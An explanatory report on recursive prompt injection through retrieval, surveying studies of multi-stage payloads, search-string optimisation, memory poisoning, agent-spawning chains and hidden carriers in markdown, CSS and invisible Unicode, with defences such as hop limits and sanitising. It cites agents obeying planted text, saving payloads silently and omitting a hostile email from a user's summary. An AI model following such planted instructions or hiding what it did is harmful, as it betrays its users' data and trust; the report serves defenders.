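# Recursive prompt injection through retrieval, and the defences of limiting retrieval and sanitising markdown

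## What is prompt injection through retrieval, and when is it recursive?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker gets text containing instructions in front of the model, which follows them as if they came from the software's developer or user. Often the attacker plants the text in a web page, an email or a shared file, and it reaches the model when the software retrieves it. This is prompt injection through retrieval. The injection is recursive when the planted text contains only an instruction to fetch another document, where the attacker has put the real instructions. Developers can try to stop this early by sanitising retrieved content, which means removing or neutralising parts of it by fixed rules before the model reads it, and by limiting how far and how often the software may retrieve.

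### How documents reach a model

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Its training data ends at a certain date and includes no private files, so this morning's news or a company's contracts have to be added to the context window.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common way of putting outside text into a model's context window. A RAG system searches a collection of documents that has been split into passages and indexed. For each question, it adds the k best-matching passages to the context window alongside the question, and the model writes an answer from both. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of newer retrieval systems, calls this control flow static because the system retrieves once and then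 generates. A planted passage can spoil the answer in such a system, but it cannot bring in a second passage, because the search is over before the model reads anything.

Agents lift that restriction. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool such as a search engine or a page fetcher, reading the result and deciding on the next step. Mishra and colleagues put the loop into notation. At step t the agent has a working memory Mₜ, which at the start holds only the user's question. It draws an action aₜ from a policy π(aₜ | Mₜ), and the possible actions are to retrieve, to reason, to use some other tool or to stop. A retrieval returns an observation oₜ, and the memory grows to Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}. The loop runs until the agent stops or reaches a fixed maximum number of steps. Because the agent chooses its next action based on Mₜ₊₁, which includes oₜ, whoever wrote oₜ can influence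 that action.

Some of those actions form a retrieval loop, in which the agent searches or fetches, reads, and picks what to retrieve next. Research requires this loop. To find out where a film's director went to university, for example, an agent must first learn the director's name. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, includes the recursive following of hyperlinks in its definition of web exploration. So an agent that reads one page and then opens another is doing what its developer built it to do, and a list of its calls alone will not show whether the user's question or a stranger's text led it to open the second page.

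### Instructions and data in one stream

A model may obey an instruction it finds on a web page partly because all its input reaches it as a single sequence of tokens. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's message, the retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Developers separate these parts with role tags. The tag for tool output means that the model should use the content but never follow instructions in it.

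Ye and colleagues found that models go by how a text sounds more than by its tag. They trained classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical text inside different tags so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tag. When they applied the classifiers to text that was written like a user's message but tagged as tool output, the classifiers mostly placed it with user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose almost steadily with this measured confusion, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest. This correlation fits their broader finding but doesn't show that the confusion caused the leaks.

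Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an older database problem that has a cure. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL into a form field, a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with marked gaps and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because SQL has a grammar, the database engine can determine which parts are commands without reading the text that will fill the gaps.

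In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions because it only ever deals with the next token. David C therefore doubts that anyone will fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but the post calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can only reduce the chance of an attack and the damage it can do.

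In a direct prompt injection, the user writes the hostile text, usually to get round the developer's restrictions. In an indirect prompt injection, someone who is neither the user nor the developer places the text in content that the model will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a request for approval in their CV. The request is the payload, and the hidden text that holds it is the carrier. The indirect form is worse for users because they are the victims, and the recruiter here has done nothing unusual and sees nothing odd. Being able to inspect the document doesn't help, because a payload can work without being visible to humans as long as the model parses it, according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security foundation's list of risks.

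### What a markdown file stores and what a reader sees

Much of the text that agents read and write is markdown, a plain-text format in which a few punctuation marks stand for headings, links, images and emphasis. John Gruber developed it with help from Aaron Swartz and released it in 2004, along with a script that converts it to HTML, the language of web pages. Programs turn the markdown source into a rendered page, which may not show everything in the source. For instance, a link in the source has a label and an address, but the page normally shows only the label. CommonMark, a specification that tries to define the format without ambiguity, says Gruber wanted the source itself to be readable. It also says that programs differ considerably in how they render markdown, so the same file can look one way in a GitHub wiki and another way after conversion by a different tool. Since nothing in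 markdown counts as a syntax error, the difference may go unnoticed for a while. A person usually reads the rendered page, but a model may well get the source, including comments and other parts that the page doesn't display.

### Recursive injection

Suppose a user asks an agent whether a certain kettle is easy to descale. The agent searches and opens page A, a review in which an attacker has written that AI systems should read page B before they answer. The agent opens page B, finds an instruction to answer in rhyme, and follows it when it replies to the user.

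The structure would be the same if the example used a fraudulent shop instead of a rhyme. The injection is recursive because text on page A caused a retrieval that the user had not asked for, and that retrieval brought more of the attacker's writing into the context window. If page A itself had contained the instruction to rhyme, this would be a plain indirect injection. An injection is also not recursive if it makes the agent request a web address only to send private data to the address's owner, and nothing hostile comes back, even though the agent uses the same tool. Page B could also send the agent on to page C, since each new page enters the context window in the same way.

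The definition is less clear when page A contains only an ordinary link, such as one labelled "full test results". Strictly, the injection then begins on page B, because page A contains no instructions. But an agent answering a question about kettles has good reason to follow that link, and the attacker may have counted on it.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection. It also described a stealthier version, called a multi-stage exploit, in which "an initial smaller injection instructs the model to fetch a larger payload" from another source. Greshake and colleagues tested this on a mock search application that used prepared content instead of the live web. When a user asks about Albert Einstein, the application retrieves a Wikipedia page with a comment planted in its markdown, which an ordinary visitor would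 not see. The comment contains an instruction to search for a particular keyword, and that search retrieves the second payload.

Splitting the attack this way suits the attacker. The part on the well-known page can be tiny, and the other part can be as long and as blatant as the attacker likes, because it never appears among the direct results of the user's query. In a related demonstration Greshake and colleagues started from a model already under the attacker's control and had it collect fresh commands from a mock server, which means that an attacker could change the orders long after planting the first text. (The commands in the test made the model talk like a pirate.)

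The group reported no success rates for these demonstrations, but remarked that their prompts had often worked on the first attempt. They did not run the staged attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, because that would have required placing a live injection on the public web for the search engine to index. The 2023 paper established that the chain was possible in a mock-up with the models of the day.

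"Recursive injection" also has another meaning. Some developers use a second model to check the output of the one that talks to the user. Schulhoff, in *Recursive Injection*, a page of an online prompting course, describes how an attacker can get the first model to include an instruction in its output, which the second model then obeys. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper on a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, calls the same attack "recursive prompt hacking". In this attack the injection passes from model to model, the attacker can be the user, and the system need not retrieve anything, so limiting retrieval would not prevent it.

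### Four quantities called depth

Anyone who wants to limit recursion will look for research on "depth", but papers on agents and retrieval use that word, or a similar one, for four different quantities.

For recursive injection, the most relevant quantity to limit is the number of hops from a root. A root is a starting address that the system trusts, usually one the user typed, and a hop is one step from a retrieved document to another document that it named. *BaRA* (2026), which presents an agent for collecting data from websites, gives its crawler a budget of four numbers: D for the maximum depth in link steps from the starting address, W for the links it keeps per page, P for the pages it visits and A for retries. The budget is meant to manage coverage and cost, not security, but it limits distance and volume separately. With W = 5 and D = 2, a crawler could open 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 pages,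 all within two hops of the root. If it followed a single chain of 31 pages instead, the last page would be 30 hops from the root.

Most agent software caps the number of calls. LangGraph, a library for building agents, has a setting called `recursion_limit`, which despite its name counts steps of the loop, not links. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, set it to 17 to allow an agent five turns, at three internal steps per turn plus two. Rashidi calls that allowance a turn cap and uses "injection depth" for the injection position, which is where the payload appears in the sequence of tool calls. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, a benchmark for injection attacks on RAG systems, use "retrieval depth" for k, the number of passages one search returns, and test values of 3, 5 and 10.

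| Quantity | What it counts | Name in the literature | Can a developer cap it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops from a root | Steps from document to document, starting at a trusted address | "BFS depth" in *BaRA* | Yes, with a hop limit |
| Calls made | Tool calls or turns in one task, in any order | "Turn cap" in Rashidi; `recursion_limit` in LangGraph | Yes, with a call budget |
| Injection position | Which tool result contains the payload | "Injection depth" in Rashidi | Not directly; it depends on the agent's route |
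| Result count, k | Passages that one search returns | "Retrieval depth" in Guo and Wei | Yes, by setting k |

Taking "depth" to mean hops when it means injection position leads to wrong conclusions about safety. Rashidi ran 20 scenarios at each injection position against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent did what the payload asked, was 60% with the payload in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and zero in the fourth and fifth. Every scenario needed only three tool calls, and from the second position onward the agent had finished its task before reaching the payload in at least 13 of the 20 trials, so the low rates don't show that a page four links away is harmless. A payload can also have a late position without being on a distant page: if a user gives an agent five addresses and the fifth page contains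 the payload, the injection position is five and the distance from a root is zero.

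## How does one hostile document lead an agent to the next?

In the kettle example, the search returned page A, which contained the attacker's sentence. The model followed that sentence and requested page B, and the text of page B then entered the context window alongside page A and the user's question. Such a chain can break early if the search doesn't return page A or the model doesn't act on the attacker's sentence.

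### Getting the first document retrieved

Many experiments on indirect prompt injection don't test whether an ordinary question would retrieve the hostile text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier experimenters made sure that the model would see the text. Some put it in the latest email and had the user ask about that email. Others assumed that the user's question would contain special trigger words.

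One hostile document usually wouldn't lead an agent to the next, because a search is unlikely to return plain hostile text. Chang and colleagues studied embedding search, in which a model converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. The system converts the user's question in the same way and returns the k passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Honest passages about travel expenses match a question on that subject more closely than a paragraph of orders to an AI system does. Across 11 standard test collections, each containing between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, plain hostile text never appeared in the top five results.

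Their solution was to split the planted text in two. One part is the payload, p, which can contain any order the attacker likes. In front of it goes a short string of tokens, x, whose only job is to win the search. For a question q and an embedding model E, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

f(x) = cos(E(q), E(x ‖ p)),

where ‖ means that p follows x. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the embedding model or read the collection, only to send text to the model and get vectors back. The search for x starts with random strings of ten tokens. In each round the program scores 5,000 strings, keeps the best fifth, and makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next round. Thirty rounds take 150,000 queries, which cost $0.21 per target question with one of OpenAI's embedding models.

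On seven of the 11 collections, a string of five to ten tokens put the hostile text in the top five results almost every time. On two harder collections, a string of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. Success depended on how closely the honest passages already matched the question, so a well-covered topic is harder to attack than an obscure one. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Larger and newer embedding models were no safer, although a string made for one model often failed on another. A string that Chang and colleagues built with a small Qwen model got the text retrieved only 10% of the time when the target used OpenAI's model.

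They then tested whole agents on real emails from the energy company Enron. They added one hostile email for each of ten questions the mailbox's owner might plausibly ask. A single agent could search the mail, send messages, list contacts and run Python code. A second system, Magentic-One, split this work among several agents under an orchestrator. The table gives attack success rates for their strongest variant, which put both the optimised string and the user's question before the payload. In every row, the hostile email was among the top five results in at least 98% of trials.

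| What the payload asked for | System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | Single agent | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | Single agent | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the payload into that email as well | Single agent | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | Single agent | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that steals login keys | Single agent | 2% | 22% |
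| Run a script that steals login keys | Group of agents | 80% | 36% |

The two rates for GPT-4o running the script are far apart. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the group's code-running agent sees only a script from a trusted teammate, not the email or the user's question. That is plausible, but they also reworded the payload for the group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several agents. The end-to-end rates also come from ten questions and two OpenAI models released in 2024, whereas the retrieval results don't depend on which model writes the answer.

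The attack is also limited because it targets a particular question, which the attacker has to guess. The exact wording matters less, since the agents often rewrote the question before searching and the email still came up. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions, retrieval fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several phrasings recovered that loss. They did not test systems that combine embedding search with keyword search or that re-rank the results with another model, and either might stop the attack.

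In a recursive injection, the attacker puts all this effort into page A. If page A gives an address, the agent fetches page B directly, so page B doesn't have to compete in a search. If page A supplies search terms instead, the attacker already knows the next query and can write page B to match it. Chang and colleagues did not test chains, but their result makes the start of one much more believable than earlier experiments did, because those simply placed the text in the context window.

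### Asking the agent to open another page

An attacker can cause the next retrieval by asking for it in a document the agent reads. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WebTrap*, using a simulated website where an agent had to click through 6 or 10 pages to find an answer. They planted one short text that directed the agent to visit a particular page before continuing, and ran each setting 50 times. At both lengths, some agents took the detour and then returned to the user's task. Detours of several pages worked less often than detours of one page.

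Liu and colleagues then built a chain of up to three planted texts. The attacker can write on pages that users normally visit but wants the agent to act in a restricted area, such as an account's settings. The first text uses the starting page's real links and headings to give the agent a reason to open a particular next page, without mentioning the attacker's aim. The text on that page presents the attacker's task as something the agent must complete before it can finish the user's. The last text, at the entrance to the restricted area, contains the order to carry out the attacker's task and an instruction to return to the user's task afterwards.

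Because the agent returns to the user's task, the user gets a normal answer and has little reason to check what else the agent did. This return also makes the attack hard to filter. In Liu and colleagues' tests, existing defences lowered the attack success rate only by badly damaging the agent's ordinary work, since the agent treated the attacker's task as part of the user's. The tests used simulated websites and file systems, and the attacker knew the layout of the public pages, which is realistic for a forum or a shared drive but not for every site.

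### Text that imitates a redirect

When a web page has moved, the server can reply with a status code such as 302, and the fetching software goes to the new address without involving the model. In March 2026 the security blogger veganmosfet tested what happens when a page only looks like such a reply. The test used the personal agent OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and *BrokenClaw Part 4* documents it with full logs.

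The user asked the agent to fetch a page containing a few lines of text that resembled a server's "moved" message and named another page on the same site. The agent fetched the second page, even though the tool result included the real status code, 200, which indicates an ordinary successful request. OpenClaw had also wrapped the first page in a warning that the content was untrusted and that the agent should ignore any commands in it.

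That page contained an encoded string under an invented status code, with an invitation to decode it. The decoded text named a third page, which held a riddle. The riddle's steps included explicit requests to fetch a further address and to download and run a script, and the agent complied. The script showed the user the answer to the riddle and, without any warning, opened a remote command line, which in the test led back to the tester's own machine.

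The script was three hops from the page the user typed, and every page was on the same server. Blocking redirects in the fetching software would have made no difference, because no redirect took place. The model read text on one page and then requested another. The blog post describes one demonstration in which a recent model followed the whole chain despite a warning on every page. It gives no success rate and notes that the outcome depends on the wording.

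### Changing what the agent searches for

The planted comment in Greshake and colleagues' mock-up contained an explicit instruction to search for a keyword. In *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed agents' searches without giving any instruction.

In one attack, the attacker edits documents that an agent will read partway to an answer. The edits can move a sentence, put it in bold, add or remove words such as "definitively" and "reportedly", or insert a true sentence, but they must not state anything false or direct the agent to do anything. In one example, the question is which drug reverses the active ingredient of Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The right answer is idarucizumab. The edited document opens with a bold sentence about warfarin, a different blood thinner, and vitamin K, which reverses it. A new, true sentence connects Pradaxa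 with warfarin, and the sentence with the right answer has moved to a block of additional facts near the end. The agent looks up how to reverse warfarin and answers "vitamin K".

The mistake spreads because a question like this takes several searches, and the agent bases each search on what it has just concluded. Once it mistakenly settles on warfarin, it includes warfarin in the next query and gets back pages about warfarin. Everything it then cites is true of warfarin, so its reasoning looks coherent.

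Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's choice of an entity e with a score, B(e) = αR(e) + βS(e). R is how relevant the entity is to the question, and S is how prominent the text makes it. The weights α and β vary between models. Truthful edits leave R alone, but they can raise the decoy's S. The agent goes wrong when

α·ΔR < β·ΔS,

where ΔR is the right entity's lead in relevance and ΔS is the decoy's lead in prominence. They don't claim that a model computes such a sum, but the formula does make a prediction, which is that decoys should work better when they are nearly relevant. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of questions whose decoy had the same kind of relationship to the subject as the right answer, and on 68.8% when the relationship was more distant.

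Those figures come from a test set of 144 questions in finance and medicine, each requiring three hops through Wikipedia articles. A separate model, Qwen3-Max, proposed one edit at a time. Automatic checks rejected edits that changed the facts, sounded like instructions or brought the total edits above 30% of the text. After each round, the attacking program checked the agent's searches and tried again, up to six times.

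The main target was GPT-5.1 in a ReAct agent, a common design that alternates between reasoning and acting. After reading an edited document, the agent searched for a wrong entity on 120 of the 144 questions (83.3%). On 52.1% it searched for the decoy the attacker had chosen, and on 63.2% its final answer changed. The edits amounted to only 8.4% of the text on average. A lookup by title guaranteed that the agent received the edited article. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the lookup with embedding search (k = 3), the attack still worked on 75.0%.

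They also gave the finished documents, unchanged, to other agents, which used GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen3-Max. Besides ReAct, they tested Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its own work and can search again, and a tool-calling design, in which the agent issues structured function calls. The attack's success rate ranged from 48.2% to 68.3% across the 14 new combinations of model and design, and neither Reflexion nor the tool-calling design was reliably safer than ReAct.

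The setup favours the attacker because the attacking program could rehearse against the same agent on the same question, and because every test question had at least two plausible decoys. The facts are not guaranteed to stay true either, since the check preserved them 97% of the time at the chosen threshold. Even so, most of the documents that worked after rehearsal against GPT-5.1 also worked on several models the attacker had never queried.

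So planted text can determine an agent's next search without containing an instruction. Salience Induction is therefore not indirect prompt injection as this report defines it, and the pages the agent retrieves next may be benign. But it could start a recursive injection if the attacker also writes a page about the decoy and puts a payload there. Zhou and colleagues did not test that combination.

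Defences that look for commands don't work on such a document because it contains none. The attack's success rate was 82.6% with a prompt injection detector and 81.2% when the retrieved text was put inside special tags. The detector's failure is partly due to the test setup, since every edit had to pass a detector of this kind. Checking the answer against the retrieved text did no better, at 83.0%, because the claims were true. Having another model summarise each document first cut the rate to 39.6%, but the agent then answered only 77.8% of questions correctly when there was no attack.

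Zhou and colleagues' defence targets prominence instead. It splits each document into sentences, shuffles them, removes the formatting, deletes words that express certainty or doubt, and weakens phrases such as "is the primary subsidiary of". This reduced the attack's success rate to 15.3%, or 23.6% against an attacker who knew the method, while accuracy without an attack was 94.4%. The word lists were made for finance and medicine and would need extending for other fields. In a two-part attack, a command filter could catch the attack only on the later page, after the agent had already moved to it.

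### Files that point to other files

Coding agents can also be led from one file to the next on a user's own disk. Anthropic's Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. Users write their project's rules in these files and often direct the agent to read others. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built such a workspace for an imaginary software engineer. Only the main file loaded automatically, and it pointed to two files on how the agent should behave and to folders of notes. These other files entered the context window only if the agent followed the pointers to them, so each was one hop away.

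Gadgil and colleagues planted payloads in both kinds of file and gave the agents ordinary tasks. The payloads could affect the current session and later ones, but the effects varied widely between the four models and between the attackers' goals. Each goal was paired with a different file, so the results can't show whether an automatically loaded file is more dangerous than one the agent chooses to open.

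The study did not examine how the hostile text got into the files, but it suggests a likely route. People share agent configurations in public repositories, and a user who copies one adopts every instruction in it, including pointers to files that the user may never open. However, text from outside rarely got an agent to overwrite its own instruction files.

### Text saved to memory

Many assistants save notes about the user and read them in later conversations. If a payload gets into those notes, the chain can continue after the hostile page has left the context window and the user has closed the session. Gadgil and colleagues compare this with cross-site scripting, an attack that runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected form, which resembles an ordinary indirect injection, the code arrives with one request and runs once. In the stored form, which resembles a payload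 in saved notes, the website saves the code and serves it to later visitors.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory to build a chain that had no fixed end. In his demonstration, described in *AI Domination* on his blog, Embrace The Red, the user has ChatGPT read an issue (a public post about a project) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Text in the issue gets ChatGPT to save a standing order to open a certain web page at the start of every conversation and follow the instructions there.

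ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had visited, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old instructions. Rehberger avoided this by also storing a counter in memory, which went up by one each time and selected the next numbered GitHub issue. This let him publish new instructions whenever he liked. One changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory, and another had it draw a picture based on its memories. OpenAI's check stopped ChatGPT from browsing to arbitrary sites but allowed GitHub.

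Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in October 2024. Shortly before, OpenAI had fixed a simpler version in its macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes that version, in which the saved text made ChatGPT send each new message to the attacker. Even after that fix, the security company Radware got a shared file to write instructions into ChatGPT's memory. From then on, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered any question.

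Other assistants have the same weakness. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates it on agents built with Amazon Bedrock in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. With memory switched on, such an agent stores a summary of each session under an identifier that usually belongs to one user, and it can recall the summary later. The payload therefore doesn't need a special command for saving text, as long as the summary includes it.

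An agent can also save hostile content without the user seeing it happen. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a run in which OpenClaw, using GPT-5.4, checked four unread emails. One was from an attacker and imitated a routine note from the user to himself. The agent saved the email's content to the user's permanent profile and left the email out of its summary. The user was chatting with the agent through Discord, which showed the messages but not the tool calls.

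This seems to conflict with Gadgil and colleagues' finding that outside text rarely changes an agent's trusted files. However, the systems and the disguises differ, and a note that seems to come from the owner is more natural to save than a command on a web page. Gadgil and colleagues also made only exploratory attempts to change those files. It seems that getting an agent to save a payload is harder than getting it to obey one already saved, and that the difficulty depends a lot on the product.

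Saving to memory can make hop counts unreliable. If a hostile document gets an agent to save the address of an attacker's page, that address is already in memory when a new session starts, next to the user's real preferences. A system that trusts everything in memory would treat the attacker's page as a root and count hops from there.

### A second agent

In August 2026 Rehberger showed that a chain can lead from one agent to another. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the user asked Claude Code to summarise a web page. The agent was running Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, which lets it choose and run tools without asking the user each time.

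The agent's normal fetching tool fails on the page, so the agent uses a command-line tool instead, which leads it to download an archive. The archive contains encoded records and a program for decoding them. The agent refuses to run the unfamiliar program and writes its own decoder. But the archive also includes a file containing the attacker's code, which Python loads when the agent runs its decoder. In one version, the code starts a new Claude Code session with its own tools and context window, and this new agent runs commands and writes files to the user's home folder.

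Rehberger tried three variants five times each, and each variant succeeded three or four times (60% to 80%). He calls the results representative of a motivated attacker but not comprehensive. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was as designed and, in his paraphrase, that Auto Mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable. The programmer Willison (2026) at first discussed it as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model never follows a malicious instruction from the website. Willison now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings turn its reasonable decisions into harmful ones. On that view, the first agent wasn't injected. The malicious code did, however, start the second agent with the attacker's orders as its prompt.

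After the handover, the new agent starts with an empty context window, so a limit on retrieval calls kept inside the first agent's loop doesn't count the new agent's calls. The limit would have to apply to the whole machine or account to cover both agents.

### What the attacker gains from several stages

The first text of a staged attack can be tiny, as Greshake and colleagues demonstrated, and it can also look innocent. In Liu and colleagues' chain, the opening text only gives a reason to visit the next page, so a person or filter checking it has little to object to. The model may also be less wary of such a pointer, because it contains no openly harmful material. Chang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, working as a single agent, was more cautious when a retrieved email contained such material, for example a script. A short pointer may also help the document get retrieved, since it moves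 the document's vector less far from its real subject than a long list of orders would, though none of these studies measured that.

Staging also lets the attacker change the content after someone has reviewed it. A moderator can approve a post with a link, and a user can look through an assistant's memory and find only an address, but neither check covers what the address will return later. In Rehberger's attack, for example, the later numbered GitHub issues didn't have to exist when ChatGPT saved the standing instruction.

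Once the chain reaches a server that the attacker runs, the attacker can also send different pages to different visitors. In the Claude Code case, the site returned an error to the agent's normal fetching tool and an archive to the command-line tool. The same method could show a harmless article to a person's browser, so a user who opened the link to check it would see nothing wrong. An attacker can't do this on a wiki or forum, where they can write but don't control the server, which is a reason to use such a site only for a pointer to their own server.

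The drawback is that every stage gives the agent another chance to finish its task, abandon the detour or run into a limit. Liu and colleagues found that agents became easier to hijack as they navigated further, and veganmosfet had the impression that models grow less careful after a few tool calls. Rashidi's experiment seemed to suggest that late payloads hardly ever work, but its late payloads sat behind honest results. In a staged attack, the agent has been following the attacker's directions since the first page and still treats its task as incomplete, so it keeps going until it reaches the payload.

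## How do markdown and web pages hide instructions from people but not from models?

People usually also read the first page of a recursive injection. A moderator or visitor who notices the attacker's sentence may delete it, so attackers often put it where a browser won't display it. This works because people see the rendered page, while the model usually receives the source or text that another program has extracted from it.

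*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes an issue that an attacker opened in July 2026 in the GitHub repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Maintainers who viewed the issue on the website saw only an ordinary bug report about special characters in a key. The markdown source also contained a comment addressed to the project's own agent for spotting duplicate reports. In it, the attacker claimed that the agent was in a maintenance mode and asked it to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step could publish it.

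### How an agent gets the text of a page

An agent that reads raw source gets everything in the file. Agents normally read markdown on GitHub this way, and some also load the unchanged HTML of web pages.

HTML is long, so many tools shorten it before passing it to a model. A plain-text extractor parses the HTML into a tree, in which the words between tags become text nodes. It keeps these nodes and discards the tags and their attributes, which are settings written inside a tag, such as an image's address. Many extractors also try to remove menus and other boilerplate.

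An HTML-to-markdown converter keeps more of a page's structure. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), which examines the formatting of models' training text, calls html2text the canonical tool of this kind. By default, html2text writes headings, bullets and bold type as markdown and puts each link's address next to its label.

Neither kind of tool normally works out what the page would look like. A browser does that by applying the page's CSS, the rules for the size, colour and position of everything on it. Some agents do use a real browser, and an agent that works from screenshots sees roughly what a person sees. But a browser also runs the page's scripts. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team, describes a page whose script decodes the attacker's text after a delay and inserts it off-screen. The source doesn't contain the text in readable form,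 so an agent gets it only by running the script.

### Carriers in markdown syntax

Markdown has several places for text that readers don't normally see. Attackers on GitHub mostly use HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. A tool that reads the raw source receives these comments. Extractors omit them because they aren't text nodes, and converters usually omit them too.

Unused link definitions are more obscure. Markdown lets a writer put a link's address on its own line, under a label, and use the label elsewhere in the file. The line can also contain words, but if nothing uses the label, the program that renders the markdown drops the whole line. An extractor or converter working on the finished web page therefore can't pass those words on, and only an agent reading the markdown file gets them.

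A link can also have a title, which appears when the mouse rests on it, and an image can have a description, which a screen reader speaks and a browser shows if the image fails to load. Both are attributes in HTML. Plain-text extractors tend to drop attributes, but HTML-to-markdown converters often keep these two because markdown has syntax for them.

A collapsed block shows a single line until a visitor clicks on it. Parsers treat the text inside as ordinary text, so all three kinds of reader pass it on to the model. Few visitors will open the block and see a payload placed there, although it isn't strictly hidden.

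### Carriers that depend on styling

CSS can move a paragraph thousands of pixels off the screen, shrink it to a height of one pixel, make it transparent, give it the same colour as its background, cover it with a picture or set its display to none. The words remain in the page as text nodes, so tools that read the raw page receive them. Extractors and converters usually do too, although some check for the most obvious cases. According to *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden prompts, matching the text's colour to its background is the most common method. This also works in PDFs, and people have found white text addressed to AI reviewers in many academic papers.

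Text that is hidden when one site displays a file can be visible when another site displays it. GitHub removes any styling that an author adds to a README, the introductory page of a project, so text hidden with CSS becomes visible there. Package registries and documentation sites republish the same README and may keep the styling. But GitHub renders mathematical formulas, and Nakibly and Babo list formulas in the page's background colour as a way around the restriction.

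### Carriers in metadata

A web page also contains descriptions of itself. The page title appears in the browser's tab. Social-media tags supply the headline and picture when someone shares the link. JSON-LD is a block of structured data for search engines, which can include the page's publisher and, if the page describes a product, the product's price.

Tools that read the raw source get all of this. Extractors and converters that work on the body of the page usually leave it out, but some fetching tools put the title and social-media tags above the converted text, and a shopping agent may read JSON-LD to find a price. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* suggests that agents may also give structured fields more weight than ordinary text. Zscaler adds that this varies between agents, and it did not test the idea separately.

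Servers also send text in the headers that accompany each page. Browsers use these headers but don't show them, and an agent sees them only if its fetching tool includes them in the result.

### Carriers in the characters themselves

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. One block, the tag characters, mirrors the basic Latin alphabet. The letter A is 41 in hexadecimal, and its invisible counterpart is E0041. An attacker can convert a whole English sentence into tag characters, and it will take up no space on the screen. Zero-width characters are also invisible, and a pattern of them can encode a message, like ones and zeros. Attackers also put them between the letters of a suspicious word so that a filter searching for the word doesn't find it.

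These characters sit inside ordinary text, so all three kinds of reader pass them on unless someone has added a step to remove them. Models differ in whether they can interpret them.

Invisible characters are especially troublesome in agent skills, which are packages that teach an agent to do a particular job, mainly through a markdown file of instructions. A careful user may read this file before installing the skill and find nothing wrong, because the editor doesn't display the tag characters. The agent loads the whole file and is supposed to follow it, so an invisible instruction doesn't have to pass for a user's message, as one on a web page does. Nakibly and Babo cite tests of rule files, which are similar files that coding editors load. In those tests, poisoned files hijacked the editor in up to 84% of attempts.

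| Carrier | What a person sees | Raw source | Plain-text extractor | HTML-to-markdown converter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Nothing | Passes it on | Drops it | Usually drops it |
| Unused link definition | Nothing | Passes it on (markdown file) | Never receives it | Never receives it |
| Link title | A tooltip | Passes it on | Usually drops it | Often passes it on |
| Image description | Nothing, unless the image fails | Passes it on | Usually drops it | Usually passes it on |
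| Collapsed block | One line to click | Passes it on | Passes it on | Passes it on |
| Text hidden by CSS | Nothing | Passes it on | Usually passes it on | Usually passes it on |
| Page title | The browser's tab | Passes it on | Varies | Varies |
| Social-media tags, JSON-LD | Nothing on the page | Passes them on | Usually drops them | Usually drops them |
| Tag and zero-width characters | Nothing | Passes them on | Passes them on | Passes them on |

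Products differ, so a developer who wants to know what their own agent receives has to plant some text and look.

### Six instructions on a page about bins

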